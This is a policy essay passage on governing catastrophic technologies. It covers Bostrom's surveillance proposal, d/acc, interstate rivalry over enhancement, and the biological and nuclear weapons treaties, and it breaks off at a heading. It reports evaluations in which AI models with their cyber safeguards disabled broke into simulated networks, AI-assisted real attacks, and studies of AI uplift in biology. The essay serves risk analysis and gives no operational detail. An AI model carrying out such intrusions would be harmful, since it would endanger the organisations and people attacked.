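Bostrom classes deliberate misuse by individuals as a type-1 vulnerability. Whether a technology creates this vulnerability depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

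Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them too weak for the worst cases. Stopping all research would be a catastrophe in itself, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. He estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would reduce type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so devastation might take one willing person, a hundred, or ten thousand. Bostrom treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving a number reduces it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities cover four powers of ten, halving the residual changes the outcome in only about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of cases.

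That leaves policing that can stop almost anyone from preparing an attack, and global governance that ensures every country has it. To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone would wear around the neck. Its cameras and microphones would send a constant feed to AI systems, which would alert human officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the scheme would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

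He also argues that waiting for a clear warning is risky, because someone might use a dangerous discovery within hours or days of it becoming public, while a surveillance system takes years to build. States could in theory build the system early and leave most of its powers unused. He thinks the public would probably demand surveillance after the loss of a few cities, but that the political will might never appear without such a shock.

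Even today's most intrusive police forces cannot carry out the enforcement Bostrom describes. The enforcer, like his "singleton", need not be one of today's states. He says a single dominant superpower able to impose safety on everyone else would be enough in theory. If he is right about the danger, the long-run future contains either very strong enforcement or a devastated civilisation, but we cannot tell from his reasoning which to expect.

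### Whether the cure is worse

The obvious objection is that a government able to prevent every attack could also prevent every protest. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that totalitarian states in the twentieth century were fragile partly because their leaders died and less committed successors took over, and partly because people could see freer and richer countries abroad. Technology could remove both weaknesses. Surveillance would expose rivals early, life extension could keep a ruler in power for centuries, and under a world government people would have no other countries to compare with their own. Caplan estimated about a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more.

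Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good. But he argues that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would presumably accept more of it if the alternative were the occasional destruction of whole regions. He adds that his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes.

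The comparison is persuasive if we already know that a black ball exists, because a 63% chance of disaster every year is far worse than a 5% chance of tyranny over a thousand years. But building the system early means accepting the risk of tyranny before we know whether the other danger is real. Promising to keep the system's powers narrow doesn't help much either, because a device that can recognise someone preparing a weapon can also recognise someone writing a pamphlet.

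### Whether the numbers are right

The many-actors calculation wrongly treats each person's chance of causing a disaster as independent of everyone else's. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the disaster is beyond anyone's ability, and a 10% chance that it is feasible, in which case each of a million people has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing it each year. Each person's overall chance in the first year is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster that year is 10% instead of 63%. The cumulative chance hardly rises in later years, because a disaster that is beyond anyone's ability in the first year remains so.

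One person's decision to attack can also make others more likely to attack. Bostrom expects that a successful attack would make the idea familiar everywhere, so more people would try it. And a new AI model could give a million people the same ability on the same day.

The value of p is also a guess. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual that nothing can deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. But wanting to cause a disaster is much easier than causing one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, yet its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s killed nobody. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, which is very far from the devastation of civilisation. The 63% figure illustrates that numbers matter, but it has little value as a forecast.

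### Better defences

The calculation also holds defence constant. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that people should speed up technologies that favour the defender. He calls this "d/acc", and the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and software that is much harder to break into. He thinks such measures suit free societies because they protect people without anyone having to watch them or decide who is dangerous.

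If defences stop 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, p, the chance that any one capable person causes a disaster in a given year, falls from one in a million to one in a hundred million. With a million capable people, the yearly chance of a disaster falls from 63% to 1%. It returns to 63% if the number of capable people then rises to a hundred million, so defences have to keep improving as the ability spreads.

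Bostrom agrees with much of this. He has long argued for "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks. But he denies that this approach is enough by itself. With some weapons, attackers may keep an advantage over defenders even when technology is fully mature, and he suspects that nuclear weapons are an example. Nobody knows whether engineered diseases are another. Vaccines take time to make and distribute, but a building with very clean air protects people even against diseases that nobody has identified yet.

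Defence may also need a state, though a much milder one than Bostrom's. A landlord who cleans the air in an office pays the full cost, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the building who would otherwise have caught a disease from someone who had been inside. Landlords will therefore buy too little clean air unless someone subsidises it or the building code requires it. Buterin did not rule out stronger measures. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he discussed an emergency "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working without regular approval from international bodies, a very powerful control point that somebody would have to enforce.

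### Cyberattacks in 2026

Dangerous ability has spread most visibly in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network simulated by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had, without human help, broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Zero Energy was much better protected than the earlier network, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

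*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The test network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

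The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so the public could not get these results from the same models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, success on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. Even so, millions of people could now afford a skilled attack on a well-defended network, provided they can get a model of this quality without its safeguards.

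Real attackers are mostly using weaker tools. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency found that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI let attackers find them faster and more cheaply, often with open-weight models. In one case, an AI agent given very basic instructions took 90 minutes to find and exploit a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

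The NCSC also concluded that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This supports Buterin, since defenders already have the means to stop most current attacks, but it also suggests that many will not use them until after an attack, if at all. The finding covers attacks only up to November, so it does not show how well ordinary good practice would work against the newest models. Zero Energy followed many of the recommended practices and was still compromised. After that result the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because automated defences are not yet reliable.

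None of these attacks came near Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Companies can usually restore their systems after a break-in and repair the weakness that allowed it. Society can therefore tolerate many successful cyberattacks while it improves its defences, though attacks on hospitals or power grids can kill people.

### Biology

A pandemic leaves much less room to learn from mistakes, because a single release could start one. The evidence on AI is also less direct. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps a novice make a pandemic virus, so researchers measure parts of the problem instead.

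AI models do very well on written questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists answered about 22% correctly on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them.

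Laboratory work has given a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt virus-related laboratory tasks with AI models or with the internet alone. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

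The trial is the most relevant of the three studies, because a person has to do the laboratory work as well as understand it. It suggests that in mid-2025 a lack of practical skill still held novices back. But the models of late 2026 are far stronger, and a small benefit to novices does not rule out a large one to people with laboratory training, who are fewer but individually more likely to succeed.

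When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Bostrom also proposes measures that are more targeted and much less drastic than the freedom tag. He suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. Governments could do both with roughly the powers they have now. These measures would keep the number of people able to make a dangerous virus low for as long as making one required a laboratory and outside suppliers.

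## Public trust, legal protection and hostile majorities

Plagues and inequality may worry people who never use these technologies. Hughes also addressed people who want to use or sell them, many of whom were libertarians. He argued that they need a state to reassure a frightened public, restrain monopolies and protect those who become enhanced from the majority.

### Regulation as the alternative to a ban

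Hughes saw American technology policy as a contest between hysteria and greed, in which populists demanded bans and companies lobbied against any rules. He thought that "skittish publics" would tolerate the new technologies only if they had an alternative to both, and that transhumanists who rejected all regulation would therefore "cede the field to the Luddites".

An imaginary electorate shows how this could happen:

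| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Ban | Regulated market | Unregulated market |
| 25% | Regulated market | Ban | Unregulated market |
| 35% | Unregulated market | Regulated market | Ban |

In a vote, a ban would beat an unregulated market by 65% to 35%, but a regulated market would beat the ban by 60% to 40%. If the libertarian 35% keep regulation off the ballot, they get the ban, which is the outcome they like least.

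Regulation saves the technology only because the 25% in the middle think it will work. If they expect the regulator to be useless, they see little difference between a regulated market and an unregulated one, and they vote for the ban. This is why Hughes asked for policies that were "believable and effective". Whether regulation can win people over also depends on why they object. A noise limit can satisfy someone worried about noise, but no safety test will satisfy someone who thinks embryo research is murder.

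Europe's response to genetically modified crops seems to fit this account. British ministers told the public for years that beef was safe despite an epidemic of mad cow disease. In March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably spread to people. Modified American soya reached European shops later that year. Official advisers considered it safe, but many shoppers no longer believed them, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from late 1998 until 2004. Americans ate the same food with little protest. The beef scandal was probably not the only reason for the difference, since environmental groups also campaigned hard in Europe.

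### Safety checks and patents

Buyers have their own reasons to want a regulator. Suppose a good implant is worth $10,000 to its user, a bad one does $20,000 of harm, and nobody can tell them apart before surgery. If 80% are good, the average implant is worth 0.8 × $10,000 − 0.2 × $20,000, or $4,000. A firm that makes only good implants, at a cost of $6,000 each, can't sell them without a loss. A reliable test that kept bad implants off the market would help both this firm and its customers, though a government need not run it.

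In *Limits to the Biolibertarian Impulse*, Dvorsky (2009), a transhumanist who shares much of the libertarians' outlook, thinks informed adults have the right to modify their minds and bodies as they like. He still wants the state to make sure the technologies are safe, effective and accessible, because he expects unproven drugs, irresponsible fertility clinics and parents who want to give their children "horns and a devil's tail".

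The case of the horns is easy because the child has no say. Cases involving adults are harder, since Dvorsky also wants governments to stop people from harming themselves. He would limit this to extreme cases, such as abuse or "severely diminished lives", and admits that it is difficult to say who should decide which lives qualify. An agency that can withhold an implant until someone proves that it works is also deciding whether adults may have it. Hughes wanted proof of safety without delays due to "vague Luddite anxieties", but in practice the same officials would have to distinguish safety concerns from those anxieties, under pressure from the same public.

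Hughes's argument about monopolies is weaker as a case for the state. He feared that companies with overbroad patents would slow research and restrict access to medical information. The American firm Myriad Genetics, for example, held patents on two genes linked to breast cancer and charged more than $3,000 for a test. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent a naturally occurring gene, competitors announced cheaper tests the same day. But Myriad had its monopoly only because the government had granted the patents, so a libertarian could reply that the government should stop granting them. That reply doesn't work for a firm that dominates a market without patents, for instance because other devices have to be compatible with its own.

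### A right to change one's body

Hughes expected unenhanced people to find enhanced ones as threatening as "patriarchs and homophobes" had found women's liberation and gay rights. Some libertarians imagined they could protect themselves with weapons and superior reflexes. Hughes answered that they would be "severely outnumbered", and that a civil war would be undesirable anyway.

The right he wanted the state to protect is usually called morphological freedom. In 1993 More used the term for the ability to change one's body at will through technology. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, later argued that this freedom follows from the right to one's own body. It normally includes the right to refuse a modification.

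Libertarians could accept all of this without accepting Hughes's conclusion. *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, one of the 2002 mailing-list replies to him, pointed out that the World Transhumanist Association's Declaration already claimed a "moral right" to extend one's abilities. The reply argued that if society is wrong to interfere with people who peacefully improve themselves, the association had adopted the libertarian position while claiming to be neutral.

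The reply is right about government interference, because a state can respect that part of the right by doing nothing. But protecting people from a violent mob requires someone to stop it. Hughes needs a state that will stop the mob and also refrain from interfering with the right, even if the mob's side wins an election.

To get one, he proposed a coalition of minorities that were each too small to win alone. It would include gay people, users of illegal drugs, campaigners for reproductive rights and transsexuals, whom he called "the shock troops of transhumanism". He had at least one recruit, Randy Wicker, a veteran gay rights activist who had begun campaigning for a right to clone after the birth of Dolly the sheep.

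These groups have had mixed results in American law. The Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage in 2015. In 2025 it upheld Tennessee's ban on puberty blockers and hormones for transgender minors, and more than twenty states have similar bans. These laws show that legislatures can still decide which changes to a body doctors may make, although they are not a clear test of adults' freedom because they apply to minors.

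Hughes also assumed that the larger group would prevail. But Britain ruled India in 1900, when fewer than 200,000 Europeans lived in British India among almost 300 million Indians, though it relied largely on Indian soldiers and officials. If enhancement gave a small group a much greater advantage than Britain had, the unenhanced majority would be the group that needed protection, and it is unclear who could provide it.

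### Bailey's reply

Ronald Bailey, a libertarian, reviewed *Citizen Cyborg* for Reason in 2005 and accused Hughes of "fetishizing democratic decision-making". He argued that liberal democracy began as an attempt to keep questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of politics. He concluded that technologies dealing with birth, death and the meaning of life belong to the private sphere, along with sex, recreational drugs and reading, and that other citizens should not get a vote on them.

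Bailey granted that Hughes knew a democracy could be authoritarian, but thought Hughes underestimated how likely majorities were to ban technologies that would help people, given that the social democracies Hughes admired were already doing so. Bailey listed Germany, France, Sweden and Britain as countries that outlawed genetic modification, parents' choice of their children's genes, cloning and stem cell research. Germany, Austria and Norway banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, while private research of this kind remained legal in the United States.

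Bailey was just as worried by Hughes's wish for a United Nations with its own taxes, a standing army and the power to regulate technology worldwide. The UN had just passed a resolution calling on countries to ban all human cloning that was incompatible with human dignity. Its wording was ambiguous, but Bailey warned that transhumanists might like the next one even less. A binding global ban would be much harder to escape than a national one, because people could not travel to a clinic abroad.

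Bailey's most serious example was compulsory sterilisation. Hughes had admitted that American eugenics was a bad idea, but Bailey complained that he failed to stress that elected representatives, rather than corporations, had ordered tens of thousands of people to be sterilised.

The history counts against Hughes more strongly than Bailey suggested. A minority facing a hostile legislature would normally turn to the courts, but in 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. The United States was a constitutional democracy at the time, yet neither Virginia's legislature nor the Supreme Court protected the people the law targeted.

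Bailey's list of European bans was too broad, though. Britain already allowed research on embryonic stem cells, and in 2004 its regulator had licensed scientists to create cloned embryos for research. His claim about the private sphere is also a claim about what governments should do, and he needs some institution to hold them to it, most likely a constitution and judges willing to enforce it. Even his ideal therefore seems to require a state, if a very limited one.

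Bailey's examples are good reasons not to trust the state with these technologies, but poor evidence that it will lose control of them. When a government bans stem cell lines and its laboratories obey, it is shaping biotechnology, whether or not the ban is wise. Sterilisation shows a more limited power, since many victims were confined in public institutions and could not escape. Bailey still expected libertarians to "win the future", because the new technologies would make Hughes's plans for government health care look quaint. He did not explain how the bans he had listed would end.

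### The votes on data centres

In November 2026 American voters showed how quickly distrust can turn into restriction. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3 about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. The industry lost 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that favoured them. Some of the measures were only advisory. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports a total of 47 measures and finds that the side favouring restrictions typically won about 77% of the vote.

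Fear of AI does not seem to have been the main reason. Lundry, a pollster, thinks people were voting on the cost of living, and Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* comes to a similar conclusion. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land use. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found that by October half of Americans opposed a data centre within three miles of their home, up from 28% in January.

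Regulation could address most of these complaints, for example by making operators pay for new power lines, but few ballots offered such rules. An exception was Perry, Ohio, where voters required developers who want certain tax breaks to first give the community financial guarantees. Most of the other measures were closer to a yes-or-no choice, which is when a ban wins in the imaginary electorate.

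Approval by local officials did not reassure people either. The council in Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres, and voters overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Hughes would presumably say that these voters did not trust their regulator.

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The result is awkward for him because he recommended this kind of moderate regulation. However, the ballot did not use the words "data center", and Lundry found that restrictions did worse without them, averaging 64% instead of 76%.

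These places are not a fair sample of the country, because in many of them opponents had organised to get a vote. The measures also restrict where companies can build data centres, which is much less than restricting AI, since a town that bans data centres can still use models that run in another state.

### IVF in Britain

The world's first baby conceived by IVF was born in England in 1978, when Britain had no law on the subject. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) describes how the government appointed a committee of sixteen people in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. By November 1983 the committee had counted eight letters in favour of IVF, 123 against IVF or surrogacy and 284 against experiments on embryos. The ratio of 50 to 1 was discouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the average citizen thought, because people who write such letters tend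 to feel strongly.

The committee proposed to allow research on embryos until fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that time the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks where the body will form, and the embryo soon loses the ability to split into twins. Warnock insisted on a number of days because scientists could argue forever about stages of development. "You could just draw the line at that point", she said in an interview quoted in *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* (Franklin, 2020). Seven of the sixteen members dissented over embryo research. Franklin describes the result as a bargain that let scientists continue their research if they accepted very strict oversight, backed by criminal law.

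Parliament almost banned embryo research instead. In 1985 it quickly outlawed commercial surrogacy agencies, according to a speech in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates. The same year the MP Enoch Powell introduced a bill to prohibit research on human embryos. The bill's opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time, according to Progress Educational Trust's *How did we get here*. Scientists and doctors meanwhile set up a voluntary licensing body. In 1990 Parliament passed a law that allowed the research and created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). The promise of public accountability through the HFEA was crucial to passing the law, according to *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of clinic staff.

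IVF has since become ordinary. HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) reports that about 1 in 31 British births in 2024 resulted from IVF, compared with 1 in 65 in 2004. Regulation clearly came before wide use, but it may not have come before wide acceptance. Times Higher Education's *Fertile ground for debate*, a review of a book on the controversy, notes that the government delayed the law until friendly newspapers and a very effective campaign by scientists had helped move opinion in favour of research. The voluntary licences may also have reassured some people before the law did.

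The United States has no national regulator like the HFEA. ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026) gives the American total for 2024, which is nearly 3% of births, not far below the British share. Americans evidently came to accept IVF without Hughes's strong regulator.

A trusted regulator seems to matter more for techniques that people find stranger than IVF. The HFEA later approved stem cell research, embryos combining human DNA with animal eggs, and embryo testing to find a match for a sick sibling. The political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, whom Franklin quotes, observe that none of these caused the uproar or deadlock seen in Germany and the United States, perhaps because the public was consulted each time. In 2015 Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, which uses part of another woman's egg to prevent an inherited disease.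 That December, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it.

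## Rivalry between states

Britain and the United States could make opposite decisions about mitochondrial donation because neither country lost anything by the other's choice. But if a technology made soldiers or workers much more capable, a government might permit it against the wishes of its voters, for fear that a rival would permit it first. Some writers conclude that enhancement is inevitable, whatever ethicists say.

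### Why a ban might collapse

William Gardner made this argument in *Can Human Genetic Enhancement Be Prohibited?* (1995). Parents compete to raise able children, and nations compete for skilled workers. Nobody falls behind by obeying a ban on genetic enhancement while everyone else does too. Once some parents or nations break it, the others have a stronger reason to break it, so each breach weakens the ban further. As in the two-person game with a small absolute gain, everyone may end up using enhancement even though most would have preferred the ban to last.

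How many countries break a ban depends on how readily each follows the others. Suppose that one of ten countries will break the ban whatever the others do, a second will follow once one has broken it, a third once two have, and so on. All ten end up breaking it. But if the second country would wait until two others had broken the ban, only the first country breaks it. Gardner's argument therefore shows that a ban is fragile, but not that it must fail.

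Robert and Baylis (2004), in *The inevitability of genetic enhancement technologies*, make the same forecast for a different reason. They find some of the ethical objections persuasive but do not expect them to stop anyone, because people have come to see themselves as masters of the human evolutionary future. They advise steering enhancement instead of banning it, since many of the objections justify only caution. Their claim of inevitability is weaker than Gardner's because a worldview can change. Baylis herself later campaigned for a moratorium on one form of genetic technology.

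### Haiden's case for a world state

Haiden (2022), in *Regulating Human Enhancement Technologies*, gives the fullest version of the argument from rivalry. He thinks a government could regulate enhancement at home, because the average citizen has few means of evading a sophisticated regulator. But he expects that the state won't want to stop people from enhancing themselves, whereas the Extropians expected people to escape the state.

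He starts from anarchy, which in international relations means only that no power stands above states. International institutions exist, but they have no forces of their own to defend a country or punish one that breaks its commitments.

Promises between rivals are therefore hard to trust. If one country disarms, the other gains by attacking it, so neither disarms even if both want peace. Agreement is especially difficult when it would shift the balance of power, because the country that gains strength cannot commit to not using it later. Haiden's example is the Soviet demand for several Finnish islands in 1939. Finland considered the islands vital to its defence and refused, and the Soviet Union invaded.

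He also imagines two hostile countries, each considering making its soldiers tougher and switching off their empathy. A group of ethicists in each country promises to sabotage its own government's programme. Even if both groups are sincere, neither can know whether the other will succeed. If only one does, its country will lose to the enemy's enhanced soldiers.

National regulators face a milder version of the same choice. Strictly enforcing a global agreement puts a regulator's own country at a disadvantage if others cheat, and quietly permitting enhancement gives it an advantage. Haiden concludes that regulators have every incentive to cheat. The threat of retaliation has so far prevented nuclear war, but it does not solve this problem, because enhancing one's own population looks more like spending on schools than like an attack.

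Haiden then considers three ways to soften anarchy without abolishing it, and finds that each falls short.

International institutions can monitor agreements and bring the same governments together repeatedly, so a state that cheats finds it hard to get support later. But cheating becomes more tempting as the gain grows. Many people might dope for the Olympics, though hardly anyone would for a friendly bicycle race. States also choose which treaties to join. Those leading in enhancement would have little reason to sign, while those behind would sign in the hope of catching up. Haiden notes that almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, which cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but that substitutes for those chemicals were already available.

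An all-democratic world might have fewer wars, since democracies rarely fight one another. They still compete for trade, as the United States and Japan did while allied. Haiden expects voters to throw out leaders who let their country fall behind.

Norms can also change what governments do, and he accepts that a taboo has formed around nuclear weapons. But American officers considered using them in the Korean War despite the emerging taboo, and Russia has since lowered its stated threshold for using them. The norms that spread most easily, such as votes for women, do not threaten a state's power.

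That leaves a world state, which Bertrand Russell proposed in 1958 as the only way to prevent nuclear war. Haiden doesn't want anyone to impose it by force. He hopes philosophers will gradually persuade people to feel as much solidarity with foreigners as with their fellow citizens.

### The size and speed of the advantage

Whether a country benefits from cheating depends on how large the gain is, how soon it comes and how quickly its rival finds out. Suppose two countries agree not to use an enhancement, and the agreement is worth 1 unit a year to each. A country that cheats gets an extra gain every year until its rival finds out. The rival then enhances too, and neither gets anything from then on. If governments value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, keeping the agreement forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10 units. The table shows the value of cheating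 for different gains and chances of discovery at the end of each year.

| Extra gain per year | 5% chance of discovery | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 41.4 | 21.4 | 10.9 |

If g is the extra gain from cheating and q is the chance of discovery, cheating is worth (1 + g)/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)), which exceeds 10 whenever g is greater than 9q. Inspections that make discovery ten times as likely therefore let the agreement hold when the gain from cheating is ten times as large. This assumes that each country expects the other to comply. A country that expects its rival to cheat has no reason to hold back, which is the situation Haiden has in mind.

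The table also assumes that the gain begins at once, but an edited embryo takes about twenty years to become a soldier or an engineer. With a 5% chance of discovery each year, cheating is worthwhile if an immediate gain exceeds 0.45, but a gain that begins after twenty years must exceed 10. After twenty years, only one year's births would have reached working age, and filling the workforce with edited people would take about another forty years. The technology is not ready either. De Araujo (2017), in *Editing the Genome of Human Beings*, defended genetic enhancement but thought the tools too unreliable to use on embryos that would become children.

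Haiden's argument applies much better to technologies that work quickly on adults, such as a drug that keeps soldiers alert or an implant for pilots. It applies even better to AI, because a new model can change an army's capabilities within months.

Cheating is also easier to hide on a small scale. A government might hide a few hundred enhanced soldiers at a military base, but the economic advantage Haiden describes would need millions of enhanced workers, who would be very hard to hide along with their doctors and clinics. Economic rivalry is also milder than military rivalry, because a more productive neighbour sells better goods and can afford to buy more.

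### Whether a world state could arise

Haiden's solution, a world state, runs into the problem it is meant to solve. If states cannot trust each other to give up an enhancement, they will find it much harder to give up their armies, and the first to do so would be defenceless against the rest. Haiden answers that solidarity will come first. But people who felt enough solidarity to merge their countries would probably trust one another enough to keep a treaty without a world state. Philosophers would also have to change the loyalties of billions of people before the technology arrived.

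Haiden admits that a world state might become autocratic, leaving dissidents with no foreign country to flee to, and that it might begin with a global civil war. He does not say how to prevent either. Caplan's fear of a lasting world tyranny applies fully here, and the case for accepting the risk is weaker than Bostrom's, because Haiden thinks human extinction is possible only in the most extreme scenarios.

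The choice may also be less stark than he suggests, because states have restrained themselves or each other several times without a world government. Those cases show when restraint works.

### Biological weapons

The United States unilaterally gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Its generals saw little use for them, and it already had nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons but allows defensive research. By late 2026 the treaty had 189 members but still no independent inspectors (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

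Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to settle suspicions by talking to one another. They can also complain to the UN Security Council, but any of its five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Council has never carried one out. Russia asked for one in 2022 over its accusations about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, but lost the vote. Members also promised in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* reports that the vast majority have consistently failed to submit declarations.

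The Soviet Union cheated on an enormous scale, although it was one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty. In the 1970s it secretly created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed and produced biological weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. American officials suspected the truth about the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, but independent scientists could confirm it only after the Soviet Union collapsed. UN inspectors uncovered another weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, in Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the US government believes North Korea has an offensive programme today. The US has also raised concerns about China, Russia and Iran.

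Governments came close to adding inspections. Between 1995 and 2001 they negotiated a protocol under which members would declare relevant sites, receive routine visits and accept short-notice inspections of suspicious sites. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The norm against biological weapons* explains that American officials thought the checks were too weak to catch a secret programme but intrusive enough to expose confidential information from American biodefence and drug companies. Both objections have some merit, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment.

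Some negotiators wanted to go ahead without the Americans. The chairman, Tibor Tóth, saw no sense in a protocol that left out one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Weapons Convention*. Haiden's prediction that leaders in a technology will stay out of a treaty fits this case well. A new working group has been discussing verification, among other matters, and was due to report to a conference in 2027. As of September 2026, it had five days of negotiation left and its members still disagreed deeply on several issues, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

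The convention has been of some use. Most members have probably complied with it, and no government now admits to wanting these weapons. But most governments had little use for them anyway, and when one did want them, the convention gave the others no good way to find out.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Haiden, because they give a country an immediate and very large advantage over a neighbour without them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

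The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five countries that already had the bomb to keep it, though they promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire it and in return got help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material and compare it with what each government has declared. Such inspection is practical because making the material for a bomb usually takes large facilities, whereas biological weapons have no comparable control point.

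Several members of the treaty still cheated. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme, which came to light only after the 1991 war. The agency then gained wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel built their weapons without ever joining. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024) examined the conduct of Burma, Iran, North Korea and Syria under the treaty.

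Powerful countries did much of the enforcing. The United States protected allies such as South Korea and pressed them to drop their nuclear weapons programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* records that the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, soon after a round of nuclear talks between the United States and Iran.

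So restraint can work without a world state even when a weapon offers a large advantage, provided that cheating leaves traces and strong countries are willing to punish it. But those strong countries kept their own weapons, so the treaty is much better evidence that they can restrain others than that they will restrain themselves.

### Heritable genome editing

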